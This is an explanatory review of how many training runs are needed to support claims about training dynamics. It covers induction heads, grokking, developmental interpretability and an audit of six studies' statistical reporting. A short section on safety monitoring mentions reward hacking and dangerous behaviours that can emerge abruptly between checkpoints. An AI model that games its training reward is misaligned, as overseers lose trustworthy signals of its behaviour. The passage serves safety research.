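# Statistical standards for claims about training dynamics drawn from a handful of runs

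## Training runs, seeds and claims about how models develop

Training dynamics is the study of how a neural network changes during training. Researchers examine a model's intermediate states as well as the finished model, and ask when an ability appeared, what the model could do before then, and which internal parts produced it. Their conclusions are usually general, such as "models of this type acquire the ability early and abruptly". The evidence often comes from only one to five training runs, because training a large model even once is expensive. Whether so few runs can support such a general conclusion is a statistical question.

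### Following a model through training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training begins from random weights. At each step, the training program draws a batch of text and computes the loss, which measures error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the batch. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A training run is one complete training from one random start.

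Computers generate random numbers from a chosen starting number, called the seed. In a training run, the seed usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. If two runs differ only in their seed, any difference between their results is due to chance. Between-run variation is the amount by which a result differs across such runs.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in a run. To follow a quantity through training, a researcher runs the same test on each checkpoint and plots the score against the training step. The onset is the first step at which the score meets a stated criterion. A transition is a rapid change in the score.

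The best-known transition concerns the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tracked through the training of transformer models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. In a standard transformer this takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head stores at each position the token that came just before it. The later one, which is the induction head itself, finds a position where the stored token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

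To score a head, Olsson and colleagues fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how much of the head's attention landed on the token that an induction head should pick. They used random tokens so that memorised phrases could not help. They also measured in-context learning, which is how much better the model predicts when it has more text to go on, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the two scores rose together. The gap in loss was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and about 0.4 nats afterwards. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

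The spacing of checkpoints limits how well anyone can tell whether a change was abrupt. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, for their small models. For most of the larger ones, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had 15 checkpoints at doubling intervals. One fell at 2.15 billion tokens and, in the models that kept the same number of tokens per step, the next fell at 4.3 billion, so only one checkpoint lies inside the window of the change. A jump and a steady climb would look much alike there, and the researchers counted co-occurrence across 15 points as weaker evidence.

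### Four kinds of claim

A claim about training dynamics can be about whether something appears, when it appears, the order in which things appear, or what causes what. Evidence for one kind of claim is often not evidence for another.

The best supported claim about induction heads is that they appear. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once and found induction heads in all those with two or more layers, but in no ordinary one-layer model. Two outside checks accompanied the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads form reliably in two-layer models without the usual feed-forward (MLP) layers. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Lieberum checked finished models, so his results don't show when the heads formed. The natural statistic for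 a claim that a structure appears is the success rate, the share of runs in which it does.

Claims about timing are more delicate. The main figure is a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the same paper puts the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models, so the number depends on the models considered. A claim about how onset varies with some other quantity may generalize better than a claim about when onset occurs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives one such relation for a simplified task and a modified transformer. The time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length (the amount of text the model takes in at once), so doubling the context length makes that time about four times as long.

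The most detailed account of the order in which a model develops comes from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters and divided its training into stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which up to step 900, then common phrases of three or four tokens up to step 6,500. The heads that record the previous token formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the induction heads between 8,500 and 17,000. The order of stages can hold across runs even if the timing of every stage shifts. Hoogland and colleagues saw similar stages with other seeds, but state that they do not claim the sequence is universal.

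Claims about cause are the hardest to establish, because two curves that rise together may share a hidden cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that when the curves rise, the model might be learning to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. They therefore tested a "smeared key" design, which lets each position's key (the vector that attention is matched against) blend with the key of the previous position, so that a single layer suffices for an induction head. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer ones. They also removed heads from small trained models and saw in-context learning fall. The result of such an intervention can depend on the checkpoint. In the small transformers of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), cutting the direct route from first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy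 by 0.01 percentage points at the end of training, but those heads did help to lower the loss earlier in training.

The causal claim has since needed revision. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task defined by a prompt's examples. They measured how accurately 12 models performed a task after ten examples. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads had about the same effect on accuracy as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Many of those heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that induction heads help models learn the function-vector mechanism. Much of the conflict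 with the 2022 result arises because the two studies measured in-context learning differently. The new findings don't affect the claim that induction heads appear.

### Why safety researchers watch for transitions

Suppose a developer tests successive checkpoints for some dangerous behaviour and finds it in 1%, 1% and 2% of trials. The developer can use this trend to anticipate an increase if the behaviour grows smoothly, but if it follows a curve like that of the induction head, the flat stretch is almost no help in predicting the next checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues raised this worry, citing reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it) as an example of a problem that can emerge abruptly.

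*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a research programme that studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the finished network. Researchers would detect transitions in this structure, locate each one in a subset of the weights, and relate it to the structure already there. In the best case, developers could then intervene before a dangerous capability forms, or abort the run. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* describes the field's aim similarly, as predicting when dangerous capabilities emerge and intervening early.

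The proposal's working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions to make them a useful way of organising the subject. The first way it lists that it could fail is that few important structures form this way. A commenter on the post, johnswentworth, thought this understated the case for studying transitions. The commenter argued that behaviour changes slowly between transitions, so an observer has plenty of time to see where it is heading, but that extrapolation breaks down at the transitions themselves. On this view, transitions matter for safety even if most structure forms in some other way.

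I would call this the better argument, except that a change can be sudden on one measure and gradual on another. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the proposal, replied to another commenter that performance on training and test data lags behind a transition, and that other measures can show it sooner, though perhaps not soon enough. In the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, for example, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the phrase-learning stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

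The programme also assumes that networks develop in similar ways across runs, which only repeated runs can test. The 2023 proposal compares networks to mice, which are each unique but have organs that fit together in the same way. A transition found in one run can help a developer decide where to look in the next only if it recurs there at a similar point.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

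Olsson and colleagues called their window a "phase change" and tentatively compared it to ice melting. A commenter on the post announcing Timaeus, a research organisation that pursues the developmental programme, objected that people use "phase transition" both for an S-shaped loss curve and for something much more exact. The commenter knew of S-shaped curves in realistic models but of no clear phase transition in the physicist's sense, and suspected that induction heads have a more mundane explanation.

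That explanation needs only parts that depend on one another. An attention head works well only when several of its weight matrices are nearly right at the same time. Reduce this to two weights, a and b, whose product should be 1, with loss ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent then changes a at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so each weight improves slowly while the other is small. If both start at the same small positive value, their product u obeys

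du/dt = 2u(1 − u),

which is the logistic equation, and its solution is an S-shaped curve. With both weights starting at 0.01, u reaches one half at time 4.6. With both starting at 0.001, it does so at time 6.9. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time in either case. Luck in the initial weights can therefore move the onset by half and leave the shape of the curve untouched.

A physicist's phase transition belongs to a large system in equilibrium. Water freezes when ice becomes the state with the lower free energy, a quantity that weighs energy against disorder. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, carries the idea over to Bayesian learning, in which the learner holds a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. To a first approximation the free energy of a region of weights is

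F = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of data points, L the loss in that region and λ its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The distribution concentrates where F is lowest. With few data a simple region can win despite a higher loss; with many, a more accurate and more complex region takes over. If two regions differ by 0.01 in loss and by 5 in λ, the switch comes at about 4,170 data points, and the distribution jumps from one to the other.

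A training run, by contrast, is a single path through the weights, so it has no distribution to jump. Hoogland and colleagues conceded in the 2023 proposal that an individual particle, their analogue of a single run, has no meaningful phase transition in physics. They still conjectured that most transitions seen in training are genuine ones in Watanabe's sense, because the same loss surface governs both. One participant in the Timaeus discussion replied by distinguishing the two ideas. In a "dynamical" transition, the path lingers near one critical point of the loss surface (a point where the slope is zero) and then moves near another. The two-weight example qualifies because it lingers near zero. A Bayesian transition may or may not underlie a dynamical one, and the participant acknowledged that nobody had yet established a Bayesian transition in a realistic network. The alignment researcher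 Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the proposal later, listed the relation between ideal Bayesian inference and SGD among the theory's missing pieces.

An S-shaped curve is enough to report a transition in the run that produced it, but not to infer a phase transition in the physicist's sense, or the regularity across systems that the term implies.

### Four statistical terms in one example

Suppose a researcher trains five standard two-layer models and five with the smeared-key design, each with its own seed, and records how many billions of tokens each run takes to form an induction head. The numbers are invented. The standard runs give 2.4, 2.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4, with a mean of 2.9. The modified runs give 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0, with a mean of 2.5. In both groups the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from its group's mean, is 0.38.

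The effect size is how large the difference is. Here it is 0.4 billion tokens, or about 1.05 times the between-run standard deviation (0.4 / 0.38). The raw figure is useful for planning a training schedule, while the relative one determines how hard the difference is to detect.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For these ten runs, the interval extends 0.56 billion tokens either side of the estimate, from −0.16 to 0.96 billion. The data are compatible with the modified design being slightly slower than the standard one or nearly a billion tokens faster.

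The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the design had no effect. The usual t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, gives a p-value of 0.14, above the customary threshold of 0.05. This is not the probability that the design has no effect. It also doesn't show that the two designs are equivalent, because the interval is too wide to support that conclusion.

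Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will yield a p-value below the significance threshold when a real effect of a given size exists. If the true difference is 0.4 and the true standard deviation is 0.38, an experiment with five runs per design has a power of about 31%, so roughly two such experiments in three would miss the difference.

With only one run of each design, the researcher would have had one of the 25 possible pairs from these data. The modified model comes first in 19 of those pairs, the standard model comes first in five, and they tie in one. A single pair does not show how much runs of the same design differ, so the researcher could not have calculated the interval or the p-value.

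## How published studies report their runs

To repeat the ten-run calculation for a published claim, a reader needs to know how many runs the claim is based on and how much those runs differ. Six studies from 2022 to 2024 vary widely in how much of this information they report. Each is influential or closely tied to an influential study. Because the six were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how common any reporting practice is in the field. They also can't show whether reporting has improved since 2024.

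The relevant count is the number of independent runs per condition, where a condition is one fixed combination of architecture, data and training settings. This number is often smaller than the number of models in a paper, and it can differ between claims in the same paper.

### How the studies are built

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, nearly all of which differ in design or data. Twelve are small models with one to six layers, with and without MLP layers at each depth. Another twelve repeat those designs on a dataset of internet books. Six are larger models, and the last four are two smeared-key models with a standard control for each. There is therefore one run per condition, unless the controls duplicate two of the small models. The paper also draws on more than 50,000 removals of single attention heads, which are repeated measurements on the same runs.

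Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so if a quirk of the text had triggered the formation of induction heads, it would have done so in all of them at the same point in training. The runs on internet books are the main protection against this, and the change developed in the same way there. The small models also shared a training schedule. Their learning rate (the size of each update) rose until 1.5 billion tokens, and the change occurred between 1 and 3 billion. Olsson and colleagues did not think that a scheduled change explained the timing. New seeds alone could not rule out the schedule as the cause, because the new runs would follow the same schedule.

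*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) likewise compared models of different sizes, with one run of each. It used Pythia, a public suite of language models with 154 checkpoints per model, and looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components said to carry out a behaviour. One of the four tasks was to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, where the correct continuation is "Mary". At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much corrupting each connection in the network would worsen the result, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Two tasks had 70 prompts each and the other two had 200.

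Tigges and colleagues mainly conclude that abilities, and the heads behind them, appear after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training. They acknowledge that the pattern might be peculiar to Pythia, because all their models come from that family and share an architecture and training set-up.

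*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports different numbers of runs for different claims. It studies grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. With each of five seeds, the network generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

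"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" analyses one "mainline" model trained on modular addition. The model turns each number into angles and adds them with trigonometric identities, using five key frequencies. The paper defines restricted loss as the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, and excluded loss as the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. It uses these two measures to divide the mainline run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), circuit formation (up to 9,400) and cleanup (up to 14,000). The test loss drops suddenly only during cleanup. The claim that these networks grok is supported by five runs, while the detailed account of how they do it comes from one. An appendix reports similar results for other models.

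According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This ties the measure to the run it came from. If the model in a second run learned different frequencies, the researchers would have to redefine restricted loss for that run before comparing the two curves.

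Hoogland and colleagues reported one seed for their language model in the first version of their paper and five in the later one. They also trained five runs of a small transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. The initial weights and batch order varied between runs. They identified stages by estimating the local learning coefficient (the λ of the free-energy formula) at each checkpoint and looking for plateaus in the curve. The first four language stages appeared in all five runs, and the fifth split further in three of them. The researchers make a separate claim about what the model learns in each stage, which they describe as specific to the run they analysed in detail.

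In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head in the same two-layer language model. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. Induction heads followed one kind of curve, and heads that memorise common phrases followed another. The main text covers one model, and an appendix includes some analysis of other seeds.

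*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of the six studies to repeat a controlled comparison across seeds. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that fills in masked words, with three seeds per condition. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, a pattern they call syntactic attention structure. In their runs this structure appeared abruptly, and soon afterwards the model improved on BLiMP, a test of whether it rates a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one.

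One study tested for causation by adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention between related words. Some models had the reward throughout training, some had the penalty throughout, and others had the penalty only at the start, for various lengths of time.

### The audit

In the table, "not stated" means the paper reports no such figure for the claim in that row. A correction for multiple comparisons adjusts for running many tests, each of which adds a chance of a false finding. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a given probability, usually 80%.

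| Study | Claim | Independent runs per condition | What the error bars cover | Metric | Correction for multiple comparisons | Effect size or minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Induction heads form abruptly as in-context learning improves | 1 | Not stated | Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500; attention to the expected token | Not stated | Raw effect: from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats |
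| Nanda and colleagues | A circuit grows gradually before the network generalizes | 5 for grokking; 1 for the detailed account, others in an appendix | Not stated | Restricted and excluded loss | Not stated | Raw changes in loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention structure | 3 | Text samples, tasks, batches or seeds, depending on the figure | Share of related words that heads pick out; BLiMP accuracy; loss | Not stated | Means with standard errors |
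| Hoogland and colleagues | Training falls into stages | 5 | Repeated estimates at the same checkpoint | Plateaus in the local learning coefficient | Not stated | Not stated; stages counted for each seed |
| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits are consistent over training and across sizes | 1 per size | Not stated | Preference for the right answer; overlap and size of circuits | Not stated | Correlations of 0.6 to 0.9, without intervals |
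| Wang and colleagues | Heads with different functions develop differently | 1 in the main text, others in an appendix | Not stated | Learning coefficient of each head | Not stated | Not stated |

### Which omissions matter

None of the six studies reports a minimum detectable effect or a correction for multiple comparisons. Only Chen and colleagues include error bars that cover differences between runs, and only in some figures and tables. How much these omissions matter depends on the claim.

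A single run can be enough when the claim is that something can happen. The mainline model of Nanda and colleagues proves that a transformer can learn modular addition through trigonometry. They tested it on every pair it had not trained on, so there is no sampling error from the choice of questions. The evidence for the mechanism is also strong enough that an error bar would add little. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Learning whether other networks reach the same solution through the same three phases would take more runs.

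Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads that lost their function were replaced, and the model kept performing the task. A single run is enough to establish that a model can keep an ability while the parts behind it change. Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models tend to have more stable circuits, but one run per size can't show whether smaller models are less stable in general or only these particular runs were.

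The same paper reports correlations between model size and average circuit size: 0.72 for two tasks, 0.9 for a third and 0.6 for the fourth. Pythia has six sizes in the range that the researchers searched for circuits. With six points, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.72 runs from −0.22 to 0.97, and the interval around 0.6 is wider. Only the interval around 0.9 excludes zero, running from 0.33 to 0.99. The 154 checkpoints per model don't narrow these intervals, because the calculation averages over them. Larger models may well use larger circuits, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, as reporting the intervals would have shown.

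Chen and colleagues give enough figures for a reader to check the comparison between conditions. After 100,000 steps, standard models had a mean loss of 1.77 and models trained with the penalty throughout had a mean loss of 2.02, each with a standard error of 0.01. The standard error measures the uncertainty of a mean, so with three runs, multiplying it by √3 gives the between-run standard deviation, about 0.017. The penalty raised the loss by about 14 of these standard deviations. Three runs are plenty to detect an effect of that size, and a power calculation would only have confirmed this.

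The result for grammar, the subject of the paper's main claim, is closer. BLiMP accuracy was 0.74 in the standard models and 0.67 in the penalised ones, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03. Chen and colleagues report this difference as significant under a one-sided Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in spread and counts only differences in the predicted direction. The printed figures give a p-value of about 0.07. Unrounded figures could easily bring it below 0.05, so the printed figures don't contradict the reported result, but the margin is thin. Other evidence also supports the claim. The penalised models never showed a clear jump in grammatical ability, and when the researchers shifted when the attention structure appeared, the jump still came after it.

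The missing correction matters most for their smallest effect. Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps reached a loss of 1.75, against 1.77 for the standard models, and Chen and colleagues mark this difference as significant too. The printed figures give a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, though again rounding could hide a lower one. More seriously, the researchers had tried several durations and picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at that same point in training. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, so a fair test would have needed new runs at the chosen setting. The researchers themselves report that the advantage was no longer statistically significant by 300,000 steps.

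Chen and colleagues also examined MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 finished BERT models that differ only in their seeds. They found no significant correlation between syntactic attention structure and either the loss or the grammar score. The same finding from three models would have been little evidence against a relationship, because a correlation across three points must exceed 0.99 to reach significance at the usual threshold, whereas 0.4 is enough with 25. They treat the result as a reason for scepticism about the structure's role in grammar, and base their case for that role on the experiments during training instead.

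Hoogland and colleagues don't give error bars across seeds, but this is mostly harmless because they plot the curve for each of the five runs, so readers can see that the runs agree. The error bars they do print, on the regression model, need careful interpretation. They show how much the results differ among the ten random walks used to estimate the learning coefficient, all started from the weights of a checkpoint. The width of these bars therefore doesn't show how closely the five runs agree.

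Wang and colleagues face a similar difficulty and have no ground truth to check against. They can't guarantee that their estimates of the coefficient are accurate in a transformer, though they have reason to think the estimates rank the heads correctly. That ranking, together with the separate tests of what each head does, may be enough to support the claim that heads in this model fall into groups. A claim about how heads usually specialise would require knowing how often the same grouping holds in other runs.

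The jump in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues report is believable without a formal correction, since the gain was large and appeared in models of many designs. This variety partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs, because a result that holds in models with two layers and with forty, on two datasets, is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. But it does not help in judging small differences in timing, such as the earlier change in the two-layer smeared-key model, because that requires the spread among runs of the same design, which the paper does not give.

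### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. One question is whether the paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars, or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with a short justification. Under the guidance, they should answer yes if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments that support the main claims.

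Under the NeurIPS guidance, authors should also name the source of variation that the error bars capture, such as the split between training and test data, the initialisation, or a complete run under given conditions. They should explain how they calculated the bars and whether they are standard deviations or standard errors. Authors may answer no if they justify it, for example by citing the amount of computation required.

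Suppose a team trains one model and tests it on 200 questions, and it answers 160 correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. If the team reports this interval and explains that it reflects the choice of questions, the interval is correctly defined and its source of variation is clear. The interval describes how well this model would do on other questions of the same kind. It doesn't show how well a model trained from another seed would do, because all 200 answers come from the same weights.

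Chen and colleagues use intervals of this kind in their first figure. The caption states that the bars on the loss curves are computed over samples of text and those on the grammar scores over BLiMP tasks. The figure is sound because it also plots the three runs separately, so readers can compare them. A paper with only one of those runs could have printed the same bars and caption and given the same answer to the checklist.

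The question doesn't cover whether the error bars reflect the kind of variation that the claim generalizes over, so authors and reviewers have to check this themselves. For a claim about how a type of model develops, the relevant variation is between training runs. An author who answers "no" because a second run was too expensive tells the reader more about the strength of such a claim than one who answers "yes" because the error bars were computed over 200 prompts.

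## What counts as an independent observation

The 200 answers in the checklist example all came from one model, so they count as one observation of training. The same applies to the attention heads of one model, which trained together on the same batches, and to the checkpoints of one run, each of which continues from the one before.

### Pseudoreplication

Treating several measurements of one run as if they came from separate runs is an error that Hurlbert (1984) called pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher studying how fast maple leaves decompose on a lake bottom places eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at one spot 10 metres deep, and finds a significant difference. The test is valid for the two spots, but it doesn't show that the two depths differ, because two spots at the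 same depth might differ just as much. In a training study, the bags correspond to prompts, the spots to runs and the depths to designs.

Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological field experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests. In one variety, temporal pseudoreplication, researchers measure the same unit on several dates and count the dates as replicates. This mistake is easy to make with checkpoints. Suppose a researcher trains one model at a high learning rate and another at a low one, saves 50 checkpoints of each, and runs a t-test on the two sets of 50 scores. The test assumes that the 100 scores come from 100 separate runs, but they come from only two.

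Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run and takes the sample size to be a million. The student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Krishnamachari recommends finding the level at which the experiment draws new random conditions, reducing each run to one number, and calculating the statistics from those numbers. Hurlbert gives much the same advice. For a claim about onset, the number could be the onset step. All the checkpoints help to measure that step, but they don't add to the sample size.

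Hurlbert accepted unreplicated experiments, since replication is often impossible for something as large as a lake, but he objected to significance tests that make the results look more rigorous than they are.

Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstanding hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Hurlbert, replying to critics twenty years after the original paper, pointed out that some kinds of unreplicated experiment permit valid tests. For training runs, much of the dispute depends on how much runs differ, which researchers can measure, and one run can represent the rest if they hardly differ.

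### More prompts or more runs

Suppose a researcher trains R models of the same design and gives each one m fresh prompts. Let B be the between-run standard deviation (SD) of the models' true scores, and let P be the SD of the scores on single prompts within a run. The average over all the answers then has the variance

B²/R + P²/(R × m).

The number of prompts appears only in the second term. However many prompts the researcher adds, the variance can't fall below B²/R.

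In this example, the between-run SD is 4 points and the per-prompt SD is 40. The per-prompt SD is 40 when a right answer scores 100, a wrong one scores 0, and the model is right 80% of the time. The standard error is the square root of the total variance.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Variance from runs | Variance from prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
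| 1 | 10,000 | 16 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 1.9 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts on a single model barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over five models cuts it nearly in half, but requires four more training runs. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect.

A researcher with one run can't see any of this in the data. Applied to the 10,000 prompts alone, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.4 points (40/√10,000), a tenth of the correct figure for a claim about the design. The formula omits B, which takes at least two runs to estimate.

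The same omission produces false findings. Suppose a researcher compares two runs that differ only in their seeds, using a test that treats the prompts as the sample. With the figures above, the p-value will fall below 0.05 in about 17% of such comparisons at 100 prompts per run, 55% at 1,000 and 85% at 10,000. Hurlbert made a similar calculation for beetles in two halves of a field, one of them sprayed with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. As the samples per half rose from 3 to 300, the rate of false findings rose from 6% to 88%. The two halves, like the two runs, really do differ a little, and a test on a larger sample is more likely to detect that difference, which the researcher then credits to the treatment.

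The formula assumes fresh prompts for every run. Researchers usually give all their models the same test, so a test that happens to be hard lowers every score, and adding runs doesn't average this out. With five runs on the same 1,000 prompts, the standard error is between 1.9 and 2.2 points, depending on how consistently the same prompts are hard across models.

### How much runs really differ

A shared test also affects how researchers should read the spread between runs. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, shows that when all runs take the same test of n examples, the expected variance of their scores is

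(1 − 1/n) × (true between-run variance) + (1/n) × (average variance on a single example).

The second part arises because two equally good models make different mistakes, so one may happen to get more of these examples right without being better on new ones.

Jordan separated real differences between models from test-set noise by training the same small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.03. The quarter of models that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

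For accuracy of this kind, a single run is nearly as good as many, so Schank's scepticism would do little harm. Jordan also found cases where it would do more harm. When training lasted 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true SD was 0.52 points. Across 1,000 repeats of fine-tuning the larger version of BERT (training it further on a narrower task), it was 2.08 points. For classifiers trained on photographs, the true SD was only 0.03 points on new photographs but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

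Training-dynamics claims probably resemble these exceptions more than the rule, because they concern models that are still changing and often measure something other than accuracy on familiar data. In language models, the variation between seeds also depends on the measure. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model gave fairly stable results for perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and the HellaSwag benchmark, but accuracy on other benchmarks varied greatly.

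In a more extreme case, Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. The final losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%. The similar losses were therefore not evidence that a single run would be enough to judge performance on the later task.

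### Where the randomness comes from

Runs can differ in their initial weights and the order of their data, and may also involve random changes to the training examples (data augmentation) and random switching-off of parts of the network (dropout). Rounding can also make runs differ. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors often vary this order from run to run, and the seed doesn't control it, so two runs with the same seed can produce different models.

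Two studies from 2021 measured these sources separately. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source at a time, with 200 seeds each, on five tasks. The split of examples between training and test data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order or the search for good settings, such as the learning rate. A new seed normally doesn't change the choice of data or settings, so runs that differ only in their seeds give little evidence about what would happen with another sample of text.

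Bouthillier and colleagues also worked out the cost of holding a source fixed. Runs that share something, such as a data order, tend to deviate from the overall average in the same direction. If V is the variance of one run and ρ the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has the variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV.

If each run has variance V and any two runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs approaches ρV instead of zero as k grows, so no number of such runs can give a more precise mean than 1/ρ independent ones. In the experiments, varying only the initial weights gave at best the equivalent of two fully independent runs, even with 100 runs. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search did better on most tasks and used no more computation.

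Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared sources of randomness during training. They trained an image classifier 100 times for each source. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when they varied only the initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware arithmetic. Varying all four together gave a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with the roughly 0.47 expected if their variances added.

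Training amplifies tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent and left everything else identical. After three passes through the data, one model had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. By the end of training the accuracy gap had nearly closed, but the models still differed, and the SD of accuracy across 100 such runs was 0.21. Any disturbance sets off nearly the full variation, so a second one adds little. Networks with no hidden layer did not amplify small differences in this way.

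Jordan confirmed this result for long training but found that it fails for short training. After 64 passes through the data, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 for varying everything. After 4 passes, it gave 26% less variance than varying everything. If the fixed data order and augmentation were typical, about a quarter of the variance came from what those runs shared, so their correlation is about 0.26. Even an unlimited number of runs that differ only in initial weights would then be worth only about four independent ones. Varying the data order as well is therefore more important for studying an early transition than for studying finished models.

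Language models seem broadly similar, though the evidence is thinner. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had an SD of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to tell the three apart. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied which kinds of text influence a Pythia model at each stage of training, using versions that differ only in initial weights or only in data order. The broad pattern held across both changes, though data order may have disturbed it slightly more.

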